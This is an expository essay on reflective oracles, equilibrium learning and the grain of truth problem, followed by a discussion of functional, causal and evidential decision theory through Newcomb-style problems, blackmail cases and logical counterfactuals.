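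Some programs may never stop. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever. The oracle must then answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In the version that Fallenstein and colleagues use, the answers switch from yes to no at a single point between these values. That point determines how the remaining 0.2 probability is divided between the two outputs. Every program therefore ends up with a complete probability distribution, a property that much of the later work depends on.

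### A program that does the opposite

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below one half, then 1 − x is above one half and the oracle must answer yes with certainty, so x = 1, a contradiction. If x is above one half, the oracle must answer no with certainty, so x = 0, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

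The probabilities depend on the threshold in the program's query. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of one half, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 in 30 percent of runs.

Suppose instead that a program obeys the oracle. It asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. The oracle can consistently answer yes with certainty, no with certainty, or either with equal probability. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, and the definition doesn't favour any of them.

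The oracle's randomness limits what a program can learn from it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that no program can decide whether other programs halt by consulting an arbitrary reflective oracle.

### Why such an oracle exists

Each answer may depend on many others, so it is not obvious that one device can follow these rules for all programs at once. The proof that one can resembles the proof that finds prices for a logical inductor. It starts by guessing the probability of a yes to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1, and then revises these guesses. The new answer to a query is yes if the guessed probability for its program is above p, no if it is below p, and any mixture of the two if it equals p. The new probability for a program comes from running it for one step and using the guesses for the state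 it is then in. A set of guesses that the revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly, because the answer to a query jumps from no to yes as the probability passes p. When the probability equals p, however, the rules allow any mixture of the two answers, so the graph of allowed answers has no gap. Kakutani's generalisation of the theorem covers maps of this kind, and Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of it.

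This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure for finding one. It goes through all queries in a fixed order. At stage k it has provisional answers to the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k), and tests them by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If the answers pass, it extends them to the next query, and if no extension passes, it goes back and tries different earlier answers. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so the answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle computable in the limit. One can stop the procedure at any time and read off an answer, but one can't tell whether it is close to the final one.

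### From oracle to equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose it values every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that works out what each action would lead to and then outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2.

The agent then asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle must answer no. If the outcomes are uncertain, the same formula holds for their average values. The program may contain other agents of the same kind, but the agent never runs it, so there is no infinite regress.

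In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads and b the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability b if it chooses heads and 1 − b if it chooses tails, so the formula gives (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b, and the player asks the oracle whether b is above one half. For the second player, who wants the coins to differ, the formula gives 1 − a. If b were above one half, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and b would be 0. If b were below one half, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and b would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b is one half, and by the same argument so is a.

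This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game where the players move once and at the same time, the oracle obeys its rules for the players' queries exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the payoffs are rational numbers, each equilibrium of the game also has a reflective oracle that produces it. Solving a game can also give the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries, if their programs query the oracle only about one another and make a limited number of calls. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the game has three players.

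The equilibria are those of classical game theory, but the players enter differently. Classical game theory starts from a list of players, whereas here the whole world is one program, and an agent's opponents are an ordinary part of it, like rocks or clouds. The agents follow causal decision theory, which means they choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Each compares its own actions while holding the behaviour of the others fixed, so two such agents both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they are copies of each other.

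### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Fallenstein and colleagues left to future work a version of Solomonoff's theory in which the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, and a mixture of them is harder to compute than the hypotheses because some of the programs run forever. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle by completing every program's probabilities. A program with access to the oracle can then compute a predictor that gives every sequence of data at least as much probability as the mixture does, and this predictor is itself one of the hypotheses.

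Kusum shows that such a predictor can learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose that in a stream of bits every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, although a rescaled version learns it. The reflective predictor learns it and also learns partial rules that specify only probabilities. Whether the rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn those probabilistic rules remains an open question.

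In the proof, Kusum compares the predictor with a rival that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd ones. Because the rival is one of the hypotheses, it can outperform the predictor only by a fixed total amount. For a rule whose shortest description has K bits, the predictor's expected total squared error on the bits the rule covers is at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2, where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. A 100-bit rule therefore adds about 35 to the bound.

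The predictor is also better calibrated in one respect. Its average error, suitably weighted, converges to zero on every sequence, whereas without timely feedback a logical inductor's is guaranteed only to keep returning close to zero. But the comparison favors the reflective predictor, which receives every bit before forecasting the next, while a logical inductor often gets its feedback much later.

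### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether rational players who do not know one another's strategies would learn to play an equilibrium. Their players repeat a known game forever. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' theorem and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition called the grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because the others are also playing best responses to their own beliefs, and each player's prior has to give those strategies positive probability.

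Leike and colleagues describe a small set of strategies that does meet it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let strategy t cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. The set contains these strategies and one that never defects first. A player who expects the opponent to use a strategy from the set does best to cooperate until the opponent is likely to defect soon, and then to defect first, which is also a strategy in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Adding this response too doesn't solve the problem, because it changes what the other player should believe and so may change that player's best response.

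For more than twenty years, researchers knew only toy examples of this kind, and several theorems seemed to show that a large class was impossible. Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. A player's beliefs about the others are a mixture over this class, and the mixture belongs to the class for the same reason that the reflective predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Best responses also belong to the class, because the oracle can compare the values of two actions and break exact ties. Each player can therefore have beliefs that include opponents as powerful as itself.

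They also studied players who do not know which game they are playing or even that there are other players. Here a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium. In one example, two players repeat matching pennies forever. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each player's prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a reasonable reward, neither will take the risk, so neither finds out that the belief is false. Both players act optimally according to their beliefs but never reach an equilibrium.

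Thompson sampling solves this by having an agent draw one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. In the example, a player would eventually draw a hypothesis on which a different move is harmless, and try it. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, they approach equilibrium in any computable environment. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others converges to 1.

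Like the guarantees of logical induction, this one is only asymptotic. It also compares an agent with the best it could still do from its present position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects with a reckless experiment can count as playing well. And agents learn only about situations that come up, so their strategies for other situations may be poor.

The strategies depend on the oracle, so they are computable only in the limit. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but take the existence of computable approximations as a sign that practical methods could follow. This is weak evidence, because nobody can tell how good such an approximation is at any given time.

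### Arbitrary computable games

The 2016 paper did not quite solve Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor from the 2016 paper, acknowledge that the earlier work neither stated nor proved a solution fully correctly. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and play best responses.

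Researchers still needed a strategy within the class that could represent a player's ignorance about an opponent. For each other strategy in the class, it must give every possible course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. A weighted average of all strategies would do this if the weights added up to 1. But the usual weights, which favour simple programs, add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a program that has access to its own code and queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts, with their missing probability already filled in.

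Players who model each opponent in this way, and respond optimally, meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. With probability 1, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, for any chosen margin of approximation. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, even between equally good actions. The randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks ties.

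For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues keep Thompson sampling and give fuller proofs. The game can be any computable game, including a single endless one whose rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. They also extend the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, so players with different sets of actions can use the same oracle.

They then explain why the impossibility theorems do not apply. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, among other things, that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the first one chooses with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class does not satisfy this assumption, because it contains a strategy that in round t does the opposite of what the t-th program in a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, and in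 the corresponding round it picks an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem concerns games whose payoffs are shifted by small random amounts. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players do not randomise. In matching pennies, they must therefore either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only computable games, which rules out shifts by arbitrary real numbers. Within that class, the oracle can make the two values exactly equal through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never stop. The reply is mathematically sound, but these equilibria depend heavily on the oracle. Real payoffs do vary slightly, and it is unclear what would make the two values exactly equal for real players.

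Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions. Self-AIXI, a variant proposed in 2023, instead predicts what it will do later and picks the next action that looks best given this prediction. Its designers assumed that the agent's own strategy is among those it considers, but did not construct a class of strategies for which this is true. The oracle class satisfies this assumption.

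### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) bases a general theory of multi-agent learning on self-prediction. Twelve of the thirteen authors are on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and the thirteenth, Marcus Hutter, is at Google DeepMind.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward in the past. This works if the environment stays the same, but not if it contains other agents that are also learning. An agent in such an environment has to predict what the others will do while they are predicting what it will do.

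Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's choice then becomes evidence about the rest of the universe. For example, if two AI systems are copies of one model, or learned the same habits by solving similar tasks, one that cooperates has reason to expect the other to cooperate too. Choosing on the basis of such evidence is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be happiest to learn one had performed. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, such an agent cooperates, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect.

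Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents need no special assumption to reason in this way. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse much of the same code for both. A prior that favours simple universes therefore favours universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

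The Nash equilibrium no longer fits agents like these, so Meulemans and colleagues define two replacements. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each strategy must be the best response given the agents' actual similarities, and convergence requires further conditions. The first result is weaker because a subjective equilibrium can rest on false beliefs about actions the agents never take.

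All this requires a class of universes that contains agents with beliefs about the whole class. Meulemans and colleagues build on the work with reflective oracles and introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. An oracle answers queries about programs, while the inductor is itself a predictor that can consistently forecast universes whose agents use the same inductor to make their own predictions.

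They hope that the theory will set a standard for multi-agent learning, and they offer it as an idealised model of current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations together. Their summary of contributions lists definitions and theorems but no experiments. The resemblance is a reason to test whether current agents treat their own choices as evidence about others like them, but it does not show that they do.

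### Which oracle, and which equilibrium?

None of these results comes with a practical algorithm. The known procedure for finding a reflective oracle tests more and more programs for more and more steps, without ever indicating that an answer is final.

The multiplayer results also assume that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and hard to justify. They consider it sensible for a single agent that predicts itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

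The assumption that the players share an oracle matters most in games with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. They pass safely if they make the same choice. By the formula for choosing between actions, each driver asks the oracle whether the other keeps left with a probability above one half. The oracle may answer yes to both, answer no to both, or toss a fair coin for each. All three give Nash equilibria, and in the third the drivers collide half the time. If the drivers used different oracles but each assumed the other's was the same, one driver could keep left and the other right, even though both oracles obeyed every rule. The oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach, and the theory does not explain how they would come to share an oracle.

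Reflective oracles also vary widely, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never stops. Wyeth and colleagues point out that for every probability distribution, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Every reflective oracle makes available all the distributions that an ordinary computer can calculate, but it is an open question whether they all make any others available.

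## What does functional decision theory recommend, and on what grounds?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes, wherever something computes that function. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, because the copy computes the same function. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating, but on the grounds that the agent's choice is evidence about the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate for this reason. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with a reflective oracle defect against their copies because they follow causal decision theory (CDT).

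In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two twins each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins reason in the same way, so both will act on whatever conclusion this reasoning reaches. An FDT agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Two CDT twins both defect and get $1,000 each.

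Functional decision theory builds on earlier work, including Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010). Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a single rule that can be compared directly with the two standard ones.

### Three readings of "if"

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, and they disagree only about the words "if a" in P(o if a), the probability of an outcome if the agent performs the act. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let E stand for an average over the agent's beliefs. Each theory tells the agent to choose the act a with the highest value of one expression:

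- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(function = a))

Here "function" stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure in its present situation.

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent considers only the possibilities in which it performs the act and averages over them.

The "do" operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, which are graphs whose nodes are variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. To evaluate do(act = a), the agent cuts the arrows leading into the act, sets the act to a, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream. All other variables keep their old probabilities.

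For example, suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that it picks up the $1, it probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But picking up the $1 would not make such a stranger appear, so the "do" operation leaves the probability of a stranger unchanged. On ordinary assumptions, the agent would end up with less money than if it had taken the $100.

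FDT uses the same operation on a different variable. The agent's model contains a node for the output of its decision function, with arrows to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on that output. The node refers to the calculation that uses it, which causes no problem because the model needs only a name for the result, not its value.

The three formulas agree whenever the act causes everything correlated with it. They can disagree when other agents copy or predict the decision, or when the act and an outcome share a cause.

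### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the extra arrows in the FDT graph with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both outputs subjunctively depend on the same function, meaning that if one had been different, the other would have been too, unless a calculator made an error.

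Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would not change the color of the other. Subjunctive dependence also doesn't seem to require a shared history, because a calculator built by aliens on the far side of the universe would also show 7336 for the same calculation. Causal dependence is a special case. If someone writes down what a calculator shows, the note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively.

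In Newcomb's problem the predictor resembles the second calculator. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the prediction and the act both depend on the agent's decision function. If the model is imperfect, the connection between prediction and act is weaker but does not disappear.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. With $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one, EDT and FDT agents make the same calculation:

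- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Both therefore take one box, and they would do so if the predictor were much less accurate. If it is right with probability r, taking one box has an expected value of r × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000. These are equal when r is 0.5005, so any accuracy above 50.05 percent favours one box.

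A CDT agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, because the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent chose. If the box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. This is true for any p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

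An FDT agent may be 99 percent sure that the box is full, because it knows that it takes one box, and still leave the extra $1,000. To evaluate taking both boxes, it has to suppose that its decision function had a different output, and then the predictor would probably have foreseen that output and left the box empty. The agent reasons this way without believing that its choice sends a signal into the past.

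Defenders of CDT say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it is better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument is circular because it changes the act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between act and prediction, taking both boxes is worse. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between them. This answers the dominance argument, but it doesn't show that one ought to hold the link fixed.

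EDT's answer also has the weakness that it depends on what the agent already expects to do. An agent certain that it will take both boxes cannot calculate what would follow given that it takes one, because that would mean dividing by a probability of zero.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, is the standard case against EDT, even though EDT does well in Newcomb's problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of people without it. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

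An EDT agent refrains from smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion does not model or predict the agent's decision, so the graph has no arrow from the decision function to the cancer.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, something outside the agent's influence determines whether it gets $1,000,000, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 by imagining that a CDT agent could bind itself in advance. Before the predictor made its forecast, the agent would commit to taking one box, because this would make the $1,000,000 more likely. But it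 would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would not prevent the cancer. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to the choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares analyse the smoking case in more detail by supposing that the lesion works through the agent's preferences. An agent with the lesion enjoys smoking and an agent without the lesion slightly dislikes smoking, but neither can tell which preferences it has. If the probability of the lesion is p, the FDT agent that likes smoking values it p × $1,000 more than not smoking, because its decision function controls the act only if it has the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same example and treats the decision function as the sole cause of the act.

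Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that the smoking lesion problem makes agents choose without knowing their own desires. An agent that noticed its urge to smoke would already have evidence of the lesion, so smoking would give it no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that leads the EDT agent to avoid smoking would not exist. They advise philosophers to drop the problem and use other examples to argue against EDT.

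In one problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If this happens, the agent must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, and so of a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms the belief. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation between taking the $100 and being hit by a cosmic ray, and take the $100.

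### Choosing after the fact

In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT disagrees with both rivals. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it doesn't. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows that it is safe, and learning that it had lost $1,000 would only be bad news. If these agents can foresee their own behaviour, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind.

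An FDT agent pays because the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's function outputs on arrival in the city. If the driver is wrong 1 percent of the time about both honest and dishonest promises, an agent whose function outputs "pay" loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, while one whose function outputs "refuse" loses $990,000.

This result depends on how FDT handles observations. EDT and CDT agents update on what they see, so an agent that has reached the city no longer considers being left in the desert. An FDT agent instead uses the observation to pick which variable to set. In the city, it sets its function's output for the case where it has arrived. When it imagines refusing, it imagines a world where it would probably never have arrived, even though it can see that it has.

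In Gary Drescher's 2006 variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 if it expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents that see the million take both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, so the predictor almost always leaves the $1,000,000 box empty for them. An FDT agent takes only that box, even when it can see the money in both, because it calculates that this policy is worth about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for taking both.

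The two problems have the same structure, yet many people would pay the driver in one and take both boxes in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond to the vivid details, a death in the desert and a pile of cash, and perhaps to a moral duty towards the driver. They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to taking one box in advance if they could, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the money. They find it odd for a theory of rational choice to make an agent pay to avoid information.

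### Two kinds of blackmail

Two blackmail cases separate the theories in different ways. In the first, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse.

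An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. But paying doesn't remove any termites. It only makes the agent the kind that gets the letter when the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

An earlier version of the problem, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), shows the cost of paying more clearly. An agent that trades shares sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 on average. An agent that pays has the same expected loss from the scandal and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6 percent of cases, for an average total of $100.2 million.

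CDT gives the right answer here, but for an odd reason. A CDT agent that imagines paying supposes that the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares trace CDT's other failures to this way of reasoning. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death is a perfect predictor and tells an agent in Damascus that he will come for it the next day. The agent can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be wherever it goes. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent wants to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee.

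One remedy, proposed by James Joyce, has the CDT agent settle on a 50.05 percent probability of staying. It then evaluates its options as if it had about an even chance of surviving, although it knows that it will die. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, which would give it a real even chance of escape.

In the second kind of blackmail, CDT and EDT agents both pay. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information costing both parties $1,000,000 each unless the agent sends $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, only the payment can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if the agent will pay.

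When the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay because they prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, so they are worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses. If its function outputs "refuse", the blackmailer doesn't run the program, so the agent is never blackmailed.

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, an FDT agent may receive the letter anyway. Suppose the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment is 0.09 percent. An agent that refuses then loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 it would lose by paying, so it refuses. It does so even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 percent it pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which it pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

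Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable AI system following CDT would only partly correct this weakness. It would rewrite itself to resist predictions that someone makes after the change, because the change can influence those predictions. But if a blackmailer already has a copy of its original code, the agent treats what that copy will do as independent of its own choice, so it sees no point in changing itself. In a case where paying the blackmailer costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, an agent certain that the copy would not make the change would even pay up to $49 million to avoid having to make it. This is their main reason for thinking that designers cannot leave the choice of decision theory to the system.

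### The argument from fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares make their general case for FDT by comparing the outcomes agents get under each theory. They accept that no theory does best in every problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or a predictor could reward agents for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They therefore restrict the comparison to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across these problems.

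On this definition Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds only to whether the agent takes one box, not to why. A predictor that scanned the agent's brain and punished it for following CDT would be unfair. This answers the common complaint that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people, because a CDT agent could get the money by predictably taking one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with a set of examples and the fact that they could not think of a fair problem in which FDT loses. They have no proof, and they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For instance, suppose someone punishes every agent that acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent must lose while others may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare its result with that of a CDT agent in a game against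 its own copy, but they don't know how to turn one problem into the other in general.

The deeper disagreement is about whether to evaluate kinds of agents or individual choices. Yudkowsky and Soares compare how much each kind of agent gets on average when it faces a problem repeatedly. By that measure FDT agents do very well with the transparent boxes, because they usually find them full. But anyone who already sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. CDT's defenders can therefore agree that it is better to be the kind of agent that takes one box and still deny that taking one box is rational. Some of them, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to prevent itself in advance from making a choice that will later be rational.

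Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had committed to it. This is plausible when the commitment has already benefited the agent, as it has for the hitchhiker. It is much harder to accept when the agent knows the predictor has made a mistake, as in William MacAskill's Bomb case.

They also consider the charge that FDT agents are deluded because they act as if they could control a mathematical function. They answer that a deterministic CDT agent is in the same position, since it will perform only one act yet imagines performing others. The parallel holds as far as determinism goes, but CDT has a worked-out account of what changes when the agent imagines another act, and FDT does not.

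### The missing graph

The graphs in these cases were drawn by hand, with an arrow from the decision function to the prediction but none to the cancer. FDT gives the intended answers only if the graphs are right. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no similar general method for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

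Part of the difficulty is that a function's output is logically necessary. If an agent's function outputs "one box", asking what would happen if it output "both boxes" is a logical counterfactual, like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator that would revise the agent's beliefs to fit any mathematical claim, true or false. They cannot define this operator, so they make the graph an input to the theory instead.

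FDT's proponents describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, and an FDT agent only needs to answer narrower questions about how predictions would change. But people's ability to reason this way in practice doesn't show that anyone can write down a rule for doing it.

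Soares and Fallenstein explained in 2015 why the graph is hard to build. A detailed model of the world would contain molecules rather than algorithms, so something would first have to identify the algorithms in it. The graph would also have to cover others who reason only from a rough idea of how the agent behaves.

They also examined a version of updateless decision theory that needs no graph. Its agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some choice would lead to each one, and makes the first choice for which it finds a proof. This works in several of the blackmail cases. But in logic a false statement implies everything. If the method evaluates a program that always outputs "low", it can prove that the program does not output "medium", so it can also prove that outputting "medium" leads to the best outcome. It may therefore recommend "medium" even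 if "high" would be better.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show that such a problem can arise even when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

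If P has a proof, an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the claim about the $10 holds trivially when the agent doesn't take it. This argument can be carried out in the agent's formal system, so the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

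Making the agent uncertain about its own choice does not reliably help, as the example of the cosmic ray shows. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. Demski and Garrabrant object that an act can have different consequences when it is unpredictable. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard steals only in rare random experiments, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee such a theft, so the experiments could make stealing look profitable, even though an applicant who stole regularly would not get the job.

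### Did logical induction fill the gap?

Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2015 that a theory of logical uncertainty might shed light on logical counterfactuals. Logical induction appeared the following year. Unlike the proof-based method, a logical inductor can assign each possible output of an agent's function a probability strictly between 0 and 1 before the agent has worked out what the output will be. It can then calculate the probability of an outcome given each output without dividing by zero.

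But this probability is conditional on the output, like those EDT uses. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that conditioning on a logical fact could bring back EDT's problems. If the agent expects to take the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes, prices based on this expectation will make the $100 look like a bad choice.

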